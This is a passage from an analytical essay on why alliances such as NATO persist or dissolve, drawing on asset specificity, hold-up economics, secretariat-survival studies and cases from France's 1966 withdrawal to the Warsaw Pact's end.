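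Wallander can partly answer this charge. During the Cold War, members used the council to manage their own quarrels as well as to discuss the Soviet Union, so there was evidence before 1990 that it had other uses. But she made the full classification at the end of the 1990s, when she knew what NATO had reused. In a stricter test, two people who didn't know what happened next would classify an alliance's assets from documents written before the threat ended. Researchers would then check whether members kept the assets that both people had called general.

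Even her threat-specific class is open to some doubt. Her list of NATO's assets after the Cold War still includes Article 5 and some remaining deterrence. The members had cut their forces but kept the mutual-defence promise those forces were there to fulfil. They may have kept it because of Russia, in which case the threat it was meant to counter had not yet gone.

Later research on NATO also suggests a more modest claim, that general assets may make adaptation possible without making it likely. The dissertation *When NATO adapts* finds that the alliance adapts well to crises compared with other international institutions. But the changes have often been small, with mixed success, and NATO has managed them only in limited periods and under particular conditions.

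### Useful for new tasks, or dependent on the partners

Wallander's definition of a specific asset covers both assets that serve one purpose and assets that serve one relationship. The economist Peter Klein (2007), in *Plasticity and Asset Specificity*, separates these properties, calling them "use specificity" and "user specificity". His example is a machine that can make only one kind of screw. It has a single use, but if many customers want that screw, its owner does not depend on any one of them.

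Williamson describes a similar contrast in how American carmakers shipped their parts by rail. Any carmaker could use the oversized railway cars suited to the industry, but the racks that held the parts in place fitted only one carmaker's parts. Railways at first owned both, but problems arose over the racks, and the carmakers came to own most of them.

The same confusion arises with NATO. Wallander gives a common standard for allied communications as an example of a specific asset, because it makes communicating with states outside the alliance relatively harder. Yet she also lists interoperability among NATO's general assets. Both descriptions are reasonable, because compatible radios are useful in almost any joint operation but much less useful to a member that operates alone.

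The table below extends the ideas of Klein and Wallander by sorting an alliance's assets by both properties at once, which neither of them does. An asset is partner-specific if it loses value when used without the current partners.

| | Keeps most of its value without the partners | Partner-specific |
|---|---|---|
| **Useful for new tasks** | An airfield that the alliance paid for on one member's territory | An integrated command with shared procedures |
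| **Useful only against the old enemy** | A member's own fortifications on the border with that enemy | A joint defence of that border in which each ally holds one sector |

An invented example shows how differently these assets affect members' reasons to stay together. Suppose that while the enemy exists, each of the four assets is worth 10 a year to a member and costs it 2 a year to run. Once the enemy is gone, the airfield and the command are still worth 8 to a member inside the alliance, while the fortifications and the joint border defence are worth nothing. Suppose also that a partner-specific asset is worth 1 to a member outside the alliance, and that the other assets are worth as much outside as inside.

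While the enemy exists, the joint border defence gives each member a net benefit of 8 a year. If a member left, its remaining defence would be worth 1 and cost 2 to run, so the member would close it and lose the whole 8. The command binds the members in the same way.

After victory, the border defence and the fortifications are worth nothing to anyone. The airfield still gives its holder a net 6 a year, with or without the partners. The command yields a net 6 a year inside the alliance and nothing outside it, so a member that leaves gives up 6 a year. Economists call this difference a quasi-rent. Of the four assets, only the command gives members a reason to stay together after the threat has gone, because it is both useful for new tasks and specific to the partners.

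The command would be worth no more than the fortifications if the members no longer had tasks they wanted to carry out together. Some members may also depend on the alliance more than others. Some European members chose not to build large navies or fleets of transport aircraft because they expected the United States to provide the ships and planes. If the Americans left, a headquarters that could plan an operation but not move the troops would lose much of its value to the remaining members. The Americans would probably lose less.

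Mistrust-specific assets belong in the same category as the command if reassuring members about each other counts as a separate task. They can outlast the enemy because members may have more reason to fear each other after victory. They lose their purpose when a partner leaves, so a joint command that reassures France about Germany is no use to France once Germany has left it. But they do less to keep a member that wants to attack from leaving. Such a member may have valued being reassured about the others, but it does not mind if they become unsure of its own intentions.

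Assets like the airfield can even divide the partners. Wallander cites the political scientist Jeffry Frieden's observation that whoever seizes a mine can take its income, whereas seizing one factory of a multinational firm does not capture the income from the firm's management or technology. The airfield resembles the mine because its usefulness for many tasks, which makes it a general asset by Wallander's definition, might also make a former ally think it worth taking by force.

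## Integrated commands and the cost of leaving

A member that runs much of its defence through a joint command cannot act alone until it has rebuilt what its partners supplied. The expense of rebuilding may keep the member in the alliance, but it also lets the partners demand more from it.

### How members come to depend on one another

The political scientist David Lake argues in *Entangling Relations* (1999) that states produce security much as firms produce goods, and can often do so more cheaply together, partly because they can divide the work. But specialising exposes them to what Lake, like Williamson, calls opportunism. A partner may fail to appear in a crisis, drag the others into a war of its own, or use their dependence to demand better terms. Lake argues that states settle for an alliance when they can tolerate this risk. When they can't, they may seek more control over the partner,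 at the extreme by making it part of an empire, if that control is not too burdensome.

Suppose two states each need radar and transport aircraft, and running either service alone would cost a state 6 a year, or 12 for both. If one state runs the radar for both and the other runs the aircraft, each spends 8 a year and saves 4. In the first year, either could still go back to doing everything itself. Ten years later, one has no transport pilots and the other has no radar engineers. A state that leaves now loses its saving of 4 a year, pays to rebuild the service it dropped, and goes without that service until it is rebuilt.

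Common standards have a similar effect, though members may give up nothing when they first adopt them. Over time, each member buys equipment to fit the standard and trains its officers in the shared procedures, so switching would mean replacing the equipment and retraining the officers. An integrated command makes leaving harder still by moving the planning of a member's own defence into a joint headquarters. Wallander expects this to limit independent action for at least the short to medium term. After that, a determined government may have trained its own planners.

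### Quasi-rents and hold-up

The quasi-rent on an asset, the value it would lose outside the partnership, also limits what a partner can demand. If a member's equipment is worth 12 a year inside the alliance and 5 outside, the quasi-rent is 7. A partner that could credibly threaten to end the cooperation could demand concessions worth up to 7 a year, such as money, bases or troops for a distant war. A member that conceded 6 would still have 6, more than the 5 it could get by leaving. If the partner demanded 8, the member would keep only 4 by staying and would do better to leave.

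*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian 1978) uses the example of a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to operate and would be worth $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere, so the quasi-rent is $3,000. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is bad and offer less. If a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500, the first can push the price down almost to that figure and gain almost $2,000 a day. With no second publisher, the whole $3,000 is at risk. The amount one partner can extract from another therefore depends on the other's next-best partner as well as on the asset.

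Economists call this the hold-up problem, a term that Klein and colleagues credit to Victor Goldberg. The press owner can also hold up the newspaper. A newspaper that cannot find another press overnight would lose heavily if the owner withdrew the machine, so the owner could invent a breakdown and ask for a higher price. Even an enforceable contract might not help, because the newspaper would miss its editions while the case was in court.

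Unlike book publishers, newspaper publishers usually own their presses, perhaps because they can't wait for a printer in another city. Dependence is likewise most dangerous for allies when they need something immediately and would take years to replace it.

A party that expects a hold-up will try to avoid depending on its partner. Klein and colleagues predict that it will pay for standby facilities it would not otherwise want, or buy less specialised equipment. Suppose the member's specialised equipment is worth 12 a year inside the alliance and 5 outside, and costs 10 a year once its purchase price is spread over its working life. A more flexible version costs the same and is worth 11 a year inside and 10 outside. If the member trusts its partner, it will choose the specialised equipment, which yields a net 2 a year against 1 for the flexible version. If it expects the partner to demand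 half of any quasi-rent, the specialised equipment will yield 12 − 3.5 − 10 = −1.5, and the flexible version 11 − 0.5 − 10 = 0.5. The member will then buy the flexible version, which is less useful to the alliance and makes leaving easier, because it reduces the member's quasi-rent from 7 to 1.

Threats are less one-sided when both allies would lose from a breakup. If the partner would lose 4 a year, the member can also threaten to leave and demand up to 4 from it. Neither gains by leaving as long as the member pays no more than 7 and the partner no more than 4. Within that wide range, they may quarrel bitterly over terms without either wanting to leave. There is some evidence that such ties help allies renegotiate. Chen (2016), in *Holding Hands While Parting Ways*, finds that two-member alliances with more fixed assets tied to the alliance were more likely to revise their treaties.

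Firms can often solve the hold-up problem by merging, so that one company owns both the press and the newspaper. They can also rely on courts or on each other's wish to do business again. Allied states have no court that can reliably enforce their promises and rarely want to merge, so they depend mostly on each partner's need for future cooperation, which may be much smaller after a victory.

### Assets worth taking

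Quasi-rents discourage a member from leaving an alliance, but they do not protect an asset that another member could seize and operate alone. The political scientist Jeffry Frieden's contrast between mines and multinational firms comes from *International Investment and Colonial Control* (1994), which asks why some foreign investments led to colonial rule and others did not. He argues that an imperial power had more to gain from direct control when the income from an investment was easy to seize or protect, and when the power could protect that income without help from other states.

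Mines and plantations fit this description well, because their income comes mainly from the site. A government that seized a Ford plant, by contrast, would get the buildings and machines but lose most of what had made them profitable. It could offer to sell the plant back to Ford, but Frieden doubts that many firms would risk losing the same plant twice.

Data on expropriation, the government takeover of private property, support the argument. Frieden cites figures that Stephen Kobrin collected on 76 countries. Their governments expropriated mining, oil and other extractive firms disproportionately often. The pattern is clearer without the five countries that expropriated foreign firms wholesale. Among the most selective governments, 59% of expropriations were in the extractive sectors.

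These governments were taking over companies on their own territory, which is much easier than seizing assets from an armed ally. Frieden also acknowledges that poorer countries tended to attract different kinds of investment from richer ones, so the type of asset may not explain the whole difference. Timing also matters. Oil fields were always immovable, yet up to 1972 host governments nationalised oil companies less often than other foreign firms. Within three years, they had taken over most foreign oil investments in developing countries.

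The following calculation, which goes beyond Frieden, compares the gain from seizing an asset with the loss of a partner. Suppose an ally's airfield would yield 6 a year to whoever held it, worth 120 today at a discount rate of 5%. Seizing it would cost 50 in fighting and end cooperation worth 2 a year to the attacker, or 40 today. If victory were certain, the attacker would gain 120 − 50 − 40 = 30. If the cooperation were worth 4 a year, or 80 today, the attacker would lose 10 even by winning. If the cooperation were worth 2 a year but the attack had a 70% chance of success, the attacker would still expect to lose, because 0.7 × 120 − 50 − 40 = −6.

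An integrated command offers much less to a conqueror because it depends on officers from several countries being willing to work together. An attacker might capture the building, the computers and perhaps some of the staff, but not the cooperation that made them useful. Partners who hold mostly such assets have less to gain from attacking each other than partners who hold mines, ports and airfields. They might still fight for other reasons, such as fear of being attacked first.

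### France leaves the integrated command

France's partial withdrawal from NATO in 1966 shows how far integration can bind a member that wants its independence back. NATO's military headquarters, SHAPE, had been in France since 1951, and France had placed forces under its command. President Charles de Gaulle decided to withdraw those forces and expel the allied bases but keep France in the treaty.

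Resentment at dependence was a large part of de Gaulle's motive. Prospect's *The way we were* recounts an exchange in which he questioned an allied general, who replied that he could not answer. De Gaulle told him that no French leader would hear such an answer again. In his 1966 letter to President Lyndon Johnson, de Gaulle wrote that France's will to rule itself was "incompatible with a defence organisation where she is subordinate". He objected to subordination itself, whether or not the Americans used it to extract anything.

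France withdrew from NATO's integrated command quickly. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, French troops in Germany were to leave NATO command by 1 July 1966, and all foreign bases and troops, including 26,000 Americans and Canadians, were to leave France by 1 April 1967. *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence* records that the other fourteen members agreed in June 1966 to move the headquarters and to merge three staffs in central Europe into one. CVCE's *France and NATO* dates the opening of SHAPE at Casteau in Belgium to 31 March 1967, just over a year after de Gaulle announced the withdrawal. The allies could replace the buildings fairly quickly because they still had the staff and procedures that made the headquarters work.

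Both sides expected to pay for the separation. Time's *NATO* reported that moving eight American squadrons out of France might cost the United States $500 million, and that France would lose at least as much over the next few years in spending by American servicemen. The allies had almost completed a network of radio stations from northern Europe to Turkey, and Papers Past's *France and NATO Withdrawal Will Be Costly to France and Her Allies*, a newspaper report from March 1966, predicted that they would have to move several transmitters. They had not yet begun a $300 million early-warning system, so they could still redesign it without France.

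France also kept what the allies could not carry away, including the bases that the American squadrons had used and the large compound at Rocquencourt that SHAPE gave up, which Time's *France Adieu* describes. NATO's account mentions a school for the children of SHAPE's staff, which is still open as an international school. These assets were useful without the allies, and France already controlled the land they stood on. Nobody fought over them, because the allies still wanted France's help against the Soviet Union and were not going to attack it to recover some bases.

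France then restored some of the military ties it had cut. In December 1966 it agreed with West Germany to keep 60,000 troops there, and in August 1967 its chief of staff, General Ailleret, reached an agreement with NATO's supreme commander, General Lemnitzer. CVCE's *Political consultations on defence matters after France's withdrawal* says that the Western European Union, a smaller defence organisation that included Britain, softened the effects of the departure by giving France another place to discuss military questions. According to Blakemore at History.com, France also assured the Americans that it would support NATO if nuclear war broke out in Europe. France did not return to the integrated command until 2009.

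So integration did not keep France from leaving, and the reasons fit the theory fairly well. France had already reduced its dependence, first by taking naval forces out of NATO's command and then by developing its own nuclear weapons, which it first tested in 1960. A Soviet army would also have had to cross West Germany to reach France, so the allied troops there protected France whether or not it belonged to the command. The allies could hardly withhold that protection, so it gave them little leverage over France. West Germany, which lacked this geographic advantage, stayed in the command.

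The case is less informative about what happens to an alliance after victory, because the Soviet threat remained. That threat gave France a reason to stay in the treaty and its allies a reason to accept an awkward arrangement. Without it, both sides might have been less patient.

### The International Space Station after 2022

The International Space Station is a test case in which the partners became openly hostile. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and several European countries built it as a scientific project, not as an alliance against an enemy, and crews have lived there continuously since 2000. Its American and Russian halves depend on each other more closely than most allied armies do. The Russian side has the main engines that keep the station from gradually falling towards Earth. The American side provides much of the electricity, including some of what the Russian modules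 use, and has the gyroscopes that normally keep the station correctly oriented.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and Western governments imposed sanctions, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, tried to use this dependence. He asked publicly who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if they blocked cooperation with Russia, and later demanded that they lift sanctions. This attempted hold-up was weak because Russian cosmonauts lived on the station too, and Russia had no other station to send them to. Western governments kept their main sanctions in place, and the Russian engines kept operating.

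Cooperation on board also continued. An American astronaut returned to Earth in a Russian capsule in March 2022, and that autumn an American flew up on a Russian spacecraft and a Russian on an American one. In July 2022 the new head of Roscosmos announced that Russia would leave the project after 2024, but in April 2023 NASA said Russia had committed to staying until at least 2028.

Other space projects between the same countries ended quickly. Russia stopped selling rocket engines to American companies, and the European Space Agency broke off a joint mission to Mars. In March 2022 Russia also refused to launch 36 satellites for the British company OneWeb and kept them at its launch site in Kazakhstan. Russia could keep the satellites without OneWeb's help, but neither side could have taken over the whole station and run it as before. This suggests that mutual dependence helped save the station,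 though it is not proof, because the station also had people on board and carried more prestige than a commercial launch.

The partners also tried to become less dependent on each other. In June 2022 an American cargo ship, Cygnus, raised the station's orbit, which Russian spacecraft had mostly done before, and SpaceX's Dragon later did the same. In 2024 NASA gave SpaceX a contract worth up to $843 million for a vehicle to bring the station down safely at the end of its life, replacing an earlier plan to use Russian cargo ships. Russia planned a new station of its own. NASA had technical reasons for some of its changes, so the political dispute does not explain all of them, but each made a future Russian threat less serious.

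The station also shows that dependence can have a narrow effect. It gave both sides a reason to keep the station working, but their governments remained in severe conflict on Earth. The tie was also temporary, since the partners planned to retire the station around 2030.

### Europe's dependence on American arms

European members of NATO have a less balanced relationship with the United States. An American has commanded SHAPE since 1951, and European forces rely on the United States for much of their intelligence, aerial refuelling, long-range transport and missile defence. In May 2025 the London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies estimated that replacing the American conventional contribution to Europe's defence would cost about $1 trillion over 25 years, or $40 billion a year on average. The estimate excludes any risks Europeans would face before the replacements were ready.

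Events in Ukraine soon showed how a supplier could use such dependence. In March 2025, days after a public quarrel between the two countries' presidents, the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. It restored both about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a thirty-day ceasefire. Ukraine is not in NATO, and it may have had other reasons to accept. But European governments could see that a country at war had suddenly lost support it could not have replaced for years.

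Many of them began to worry about the F-35, an American fighter that several European air forces were buying. Rumours spread that the United States could disable the aircraft remotely with a "kill switch", which the Pentagon office running the programme denied. The United States would hardly have needed one, because the aircraft depends on American spare parts, software updates and data files that help it recognise enemy radars. Without these, an air force could keep flying its F-35s for a while, but they would gradually become less effective.

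The dispute over Greenland raised the possibility that one NATO member would seize territory from another. Greenland belongs to Denmark, a founding member of the alliance, and has minerals and a valuable position between North America and Russia. In January 2025 Donald Trump refused to rule out taking it by force. A year later he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him. He then said at Davos that he would not use force, and withdrew the tariff threat after talks with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte.

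The United States already had a base in Greenland and broad military rights there under a 1951 agreement with Denmark, so owning the island would have added less to US security than the island's size suggests. Trump argued that a country defends what it owns, not what it leases. A newspaper has a similar reason to buy its press, because an owner does not have to worry that a partner will change the terms. Sharing access to an asset within an alliance can make members less tempted to take it, but only if they trust that access to last.

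Europe's dependence may have restrained its governments, but it is difficult to say what it prevented. They did not leave NATO or close American bases. In September 2025 Denmark chose a French-Italian air defence system over the American Patriot, but the following month it announced that it would buy another sixteen F-35s. Replacing a whole air force would have been far more expensive than choosing a different supplier for one new system. It is less clear that Europe's dependence restrained the United States, which had less to lose. The American retreat over Greenland could equally have come from the threat of European trade retaliation, nervous investors or opposition in Congress.

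Moves towards self-sufficiency are easier to see. In May 2025 the European Union created a €150 billion loan fund for joint arms purchases. In general, no more than 35% of the cost of a weapon's components may come from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few closely associated countries. For more complex weapons, the manufacturer must also be able to change the design without another country's permission. That rule is aimed at the kind of control the F-35's software gives the United States. A month later, under heavy American pressure, NATO's members agreed to work towards spending 5% of national income on defence and related needs by 2035.

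Europeans had other reasons for this spending besides fear of the United States. Russia's war gave them a reason to rearm even with a completely reliable ally, and the United States wanted them to do more. The rules on components and design are better evidence of a wish for independence, because they make American weapons harder to buy even when they are cheaper or available sooner.

In early 2026 Europe was still far from military independence. Rutte told the European Parliament that January that defending Europe without the United States would require spending 10% of national income and building a European nuclear force. He had an interest in discouraging the attempt, but few governments were spending enough to prove him wrong. In February NATO announced that European officers would take over the joint commands at Naples and Norfolk from Americans. The United States kept the post of supreme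 commander and was to lead the alliance's air, land and naval commands. Europeans were gaining authority within the integrated structure, but the parts hardest for them to replace remained largely American.

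## Bureaucracies with an interest in survival

An alliance with a headquarters employs people who would be worse off if it closed, and they may try to keep it going even when its member governments have little use for it. McCalla considers this explanation of NATO's survival, which draws on the idea in organisational theory that organisations have strong survival instincts. In practice, this means that employees and others who gain from an organisation want to keep their jobs, budgets and status, so they resist closure, look for new missions and lobby governments for support. The argument may not apply to an AI coalition that has no staff of its own.

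Officials whose jobs depend on an alliance may defend it in good faith. An officer who has spent twenty years planning with allies may sincerely believe that Europe would be unsafe without joint planning. Since that belief also suits his career, an observer cannot easily tell whether he defends the alliance out of conviction or self-interest.

### Who has an interest, and what they can do

The people with the most to lose if an alliance ends work in its secretariat. At NATO, they are the International Staff and the International Military Staff, which NATO (2022) collectively calls its bureaucracy. They have no vote, but they prepare many of the papers that governments discuss. Under the silence procedure, for example, the staff can influence a proposal's wording and timing.

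Debre and Dijkstra (2020) note in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* that large secretariats also build up expertise that member states may find hard to match. A government that wanted to close a headquarters would probably have to ask the people who run it how much closing it would cost.

When an organisation's old work runs out, its staff can propose new work. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many people thought that the International Monetary Fund had outlived its usefulness. According to Debre and Dijkstra, its staff then played a key part in reinventing it as a manager of global capital flows and a lender to wealthy economies. NATO's secretary general, Manfred Wörner, publicly made the case for the alliance in a 1992 article in NATO's magazine, "A vigorous alliance: a motor for peaceful change in Europe", which McCalla cites. The new work is often close to the old. *Strategic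 Change for NATO* (1999), a master's thesis that takes up McCalla's question, finds that NATO changed in small steps and took on missions that fitted established expectations.

Staff under threat can also look for supporters. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency's officials lobbied other governments to give more, and it kept operating. Debre and Dijkstra also cite research on the World Health Organization, whose officials responded to outside pressure by playing member states off against each other.

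Officials and officers who work on the alliance inside member states have an advantage over the secretariat because they advise the governments that will decide its future. A defence ministry's NATO department may write the minister's briefing on whether NATO is still worth the money. Its officials would lose influence if the alliance closed, and officers would lose the chance of an allied command. But most of them could take other posts. A colonel whose allied headquarters shuts, for example, can return to his national army. Governments can also overrule them. NATO's members closed most of its command headquarters in the 1990s, although many senior officers must have lost posts they wanted to keep.

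Companies that sell to the allies can pay for campaigns and remind politicians of the jobs in their districts. In 1996 Bruce Jackson, an executive at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, helped found the US Committee to Expand NATO, which lobbied for the admission of new members from central Europe. These countries had Soviet-made equipment to replace, and in 2003 Poland ordered 48 of Lockheed's F-16 fighters. Enlargement had many other supporters, so this does not show that the company's interests decided the outcome.

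An arms company's main interest is also military spending, whoever organises it. If NATO had dissolved and each European state had rearmed alone, Lockheed might have sold more aircraft. A supplier has a strong stake in an alliance only if it sells something the members would not buy separately, such as a shared communications network.

### The limit McCalla sets

McCalla does not think this argument alone can explain NATO's persistence, because NATO survives only as long as its members wish it to. Governments pay the staff and supply the troops, and they can withdraw the money and the troops.

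A hypothetical example shows when the staff might still make a difference. Suppose that closing a secretariat would save sixteen members $10 million a year each, or $160 million in total, and cost a thousand employees $60,000 a year each, or $60 million in total. The members would save more than the staff would lose, but $10 million is so little to a government that few ministers would spend much time on it. The employees would fight hard to keep their jobs and might well win. If membership cost each government $5 billion a year, or threatened to draw it into a war, a thousand civil servants would be unlikely to change its mind. The interests of staff can therefore prolong an alliance that its members hardly care about, but they do little to restrain a member with a strong reason to leave or attack.

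The limit is less firm than it sounds, because staff can influence what the members want. Seth Johnston argues in a report for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, that NATO's bureaucrats played a pivotal and overlooked part in how it adapted.

Eckhard and Kern, in *A Business Case for International Bureaucrats?*, make a similar argument about NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). They accept that the distinction between general and specific assets explains NATO's development well, but find that it explains the OSCE's persistence less convincingly. They argue that international officials actively shape an organisation to suit the opportunities around it. If they are right, whether an asset proves to be general depends partly on whether staff find another use for it.

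McCalla turns to institutionalist theory, which treats NATO as one part of a broad relationship among its members across many levels and issues. A government that abandoned NATO in 1991 might have found the same partners less helpful over trade, money and the future of eastern Europe. On this explanation, the main reason for keeping NATO lay with the governments rather than its bureaucracy. But such a broad relationship would give governments reasons to cooperate even without NATO, so it explains their continued cooperation better than it explains why they kept this particular organisation.

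### Do organisations with larger staffs last longer?

If staff protect their organisations, those with more staff should last longer. Debre and Dijkstra tested this on 150 international organisations between 1815 and 2014, using a random sample across regions and policy fields plus a few prominent bodies, including NATO. By 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by successors and nine had been absorbed by existing organisations.

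The study classed a secretariat as large if it had more than 50 permanent employees, about the median. A smaller office usually does little more than arrange meetings, translate documents and give legal advice, while a larger one also has policy departments. The study did not count temporary staff, who have less of a stake in the organisation's survival.

To measure the effect, they used a Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard is the chance that an organisation which has lasted until a given year will end in that year. Leaving out the other characteristics in the model, it has the form

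h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx),

where h₀(t) is the hazard at age t for an organisation with a small secretariat, x is 1 for a large secretariat and 0 for a small one, and β is the effect of size. The estimates of β range from −1.46 to −2.32, depending on the period and on which other characteristics the model includes. Since exp(−1.46) is about 0.23 and exp(−2.32) about 0.10, organisations with large secretariats had a risk of death 77% to 90% lower than the others.

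If organisations with small secretariats had a steady 2% chance of ending each year, about 36% of them would last fifty years. With large secretariats, 79% would last that long on the weaker estimate and 91% on the stronger one. The true effect could be much smaller or larger. The weaker estimate comes from the model that covers the full two centuries, and its standard error of 0.63 gives a 95% confidence interval from a 20% to a 93% reduction in risk.

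Debre and Dijkstra describe secretariat size as the only variable that significantly explains why organisations die. Economic decline, shifts in power among the members, and treaty clauses on withdrawal and amendment had no significant effect. Their detailed results include partial exceptions. Organisations that decided by majority vote were at greater risk of dying in their early years but at lower risk later, and those with one specific task seemed to become more vulnerable with age.

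An organisation's degree of institutionalisation did not predict its death either, although highly institutionalised organisations were much less likely to be replaced. This fits the argument about replacement costs, since those costs matter only to members who still want what the organisation does.

The main difficulty is reverse causation, because members give more staff to organisations they value. Suppose some governments care about one organisation and give it 500 employees, but care little about another and give it five. When money runs short, they close the second. Staff size would then predict survival even if employees did nothing to defend their organisations. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge the problem and claim only to have found a relationship. They controlled for the members' power, wealth and voting at the United Nations, but none of these measures how much the members valued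 the organisation.

Exact staff numbers were also available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps concerned organisations that had failed. Where the researchers found no sign of a sizeable staff in the literature, they classed the secretariat as small. A few failed organisations may have had large staffs that nobody recorded, which would make the effect look stronger than it was. Failing organisations might also have looked small because their staff had already left. This is less likely because, according to older yearbooks, few organisations crossed the 50-employee threshold during their lives.

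Even if large staffs prolong an organisation's life, self-interest may not be the reason. Good staff can help governments reach compromises, and members may hesitate to scrap a capable organisation when the future is uncertain. Debre and Dijkstra list both possibilities alongside staff resistance, but they cannot tell the three explanations apart with their data.

The study also does not measure whether the members had lost a common enemy, and most of the organisations in it were not alliances. Only four with large secretariats died, three of them after enormous shocks such as the Second World War and the end of the Cold War. Organisations with large staffs seem to withstand ordinary pressure well, but four deaths are too few to show how much a large staff helps after an upheaval that leaves an alliance without an enemy.

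### Organisations that survive without achieving much

An organisation may keep its offices and staff long after its members have stopped cooperating in any useful way. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. About 52% were alive, meaning that they met at least once a year and made some progress towards their purpose. About 38% were zombies, which kept their offices open and held some meetings but made little progress. The other 10% or so were dead, meaning that they no longer operated, though they may still have existed in name.

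These shares count organisations across many years, and an organisation can change categories. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, became a zombie in 1994 because of conflict among its members, and Gray classes it as alive again from 2013, after they had resumed meeting.

All 70 organisations aimed at free trade, so Gray judged their progress by comparing actual trade among members with the predictions of a gravity model, which estimates trade from the size of two economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a common language or border. If the model predicted $10 billion of trade among an active organisation's members but they traded only $8 billion, the organisation counted as a zombie. The test is crude because members may trade little for reasons a secretariat can't change. It can also overlook organisations' work outside trade. The Economic Community of West African States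 achieved little in trade after its founding in 1975, but turned to security in 1990 and intervened in Liberia's civil war.

Gray explains the differences by the quality of the staff and their freedom to act. She had no direct measure of quality, so she used the extra pay that the US State Department gives employees in difficult cities, on the assumption that able people avoid such places. Organisations were more likely to be zombies if they were based in less attractive cities or if their staff had less real authority. One of her examples is the Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM, whose secretariat is in Georgetown, Guyana. Consultants reported in 2012 that its senior staff were highly committed but that many were past retirement age. Younger recruits tended to leave once they had an impressive entry on their CVs. Committed staff may therefore not be enough to make an organisation useful.

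Gray mentions the possibility, raised earlier by the economist Peter Bernholz, that staff keep zombie organisations going to protect their jobs, but she does not show that this happens and says that the causes need more research. Her results may also apply less well to alliances, since members might sensibly keep an idle alliance as insurance. She notes that security organisations are more likely than economic ones to be dormant by design.

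Gray (2026) puts more weight on this benefit in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*. Her revised categories include "stagnation", and she argues that an organisation in that state can cheaply preserve its legal authority and experience until members need it again. The United States created the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. When the aid ended, its members kept meeting but achieved little, and in 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which took on new work. Gray treats this as one organisation changing, whereas Debre and Dijkstra count it as one organisation replacing another, so whether an institution has "survived" can depend on the definition used.

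The findings on conflict among members matter most for whether former allies will fight. A secretariat can keep preparing agendas and paying salaries while two of its members fight each other. Debre and Dijkstra found that armed conflict between members did not make an organisation significantly more likely to die. In two of Gray's three main models, organisations whose members had more military disputes were more likely to be zombies.

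## Institutionalised alliances that ended anyway

We can't tell from NATO's survival alone whether its institutions held it together. A theory of persistence should also explain why similar institutions failed to preserve other alliances. NATO's opponent, the Warsaw Pact, had a joint command, common equipment and 36 years of practice when its members dissolved it.

### The end of the Warsaw Pact

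The Soviet Union and seven communist states of Eastern Europe founded the Warsaw Pact in 1955, shortly after West Germany joined NATO. A unified command under a Soviet officer prepared the members' armies for war with the West. Those armies used mostly Soviet-designed weapons, so in some ways they were easier to combine than NATO's.

Mark Kramer (2025), in *The Fate of the Soviet Bloc's Military Alliance*, describes the Warsaw Pact that Mikhail Gorbachev inherited in March 1985 as robust and capable of waging a large-scale war in Europe. It had also become an effective means of political consultation. In April 1985 its members renewed the treaty for another thirty years, but they disbanded the alliance six years later.

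Kramer traces the Warsaw Pact's end to a decision Gorbachev made in March 1989. Until then, Soviet leaders had treated unrest inside a member state as the alliance's business. Soviet troops crushed a revolution in Hungary in 1956 after its government announced that it was leaving the Pact, and in 1968 Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops invaded Czechoslovakia to stop its reforms. The Davis Center's *Collapse of a Military Alliance*, an introduction to four reviews of Kramer's book, recounts how Gorbachev came to accept his advisers' view that such unrest should no longer concern the alliance. A secret memorandum set out this new reading of the treaty. The Soviet leadership agreed well in advance that its troops would not rescue a collapsing communist government but would still help defend an ally against outside attack.

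Gorbachev hoped to keep the Warsaw Pact but make it depend less on force. But the communist governments of Eastern Europe soon began to fall, and their successors wanted distance from Moscow. Hungarian and Czechoslovak officials at first considered a security system for all of Europe that would replace both NATO and the Pact. By mid-1990 they had decided that there was no workable alternative to NATO, and they began to dismantle the Pact.

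Soviet officials tried to save the Warsaw Pact as a mainly political body. After Soviet forces violently suppressed protests in Lithuania and Latvia in January 1991, the other members hurried to dissolve it. They disbanded its military institutions early that year and the Pact itself in July.

The Warsaw Pact dissolved while NATO, its official enemy, still had all its members. The Pact's members had changed their view of which state was dangerous. Their new governments feared Moscow more than NATO, and a command run from Moscow could not protect them against Moscow. This fits Walt's version of realism, in which intentions matter as well as power.

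### Why the joint command did not save it

In Wallander's terms, the Pact may have ended partly because it had the wrong kinds of asset. Its members had built much of it to fight NATO or to keep communist governments in power, and the new governments wanted neither. But its arrangements for consultation were a general asset, which governments could have used to discuss borders or arms control. Soviet officials offered to keep roughly this part, and the other members turned it down because they no longer wanted to discuss those things with Moscow.

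Poland was slower than some other members to press for dissolution. According to Kramer's reply to his reviewers, its government wanted the status of its border with Germany clarified and worried that hardliners might replace Gorbachev. The alliance may therefore still have given Poland some reassurance about Germany, which was about to unite. Poland had less reason to stay after Germany signed a treaty confirming the border in November 1990.

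Another explanation is that the assets were Soviet rather than shared, so a government that left the joint command gave up very little influence. Every commander of the joint forces was a Soviet officer. In the late 1980s Moscow changed the alliance's military posture largely by itself and told its allies afterwards. In April 1989 the other members' foreign ministers met informally without the Soviet Union to discuss its unilateral troop cuts.

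It still depended on Soviet spare parts, but it could keep the weapons and find other uses for them. East Germany's MiG-29 fighters passed to the air force of united Germany, a NATO member, which flew them for more than a decade before selling most of them to Poland for a token price.

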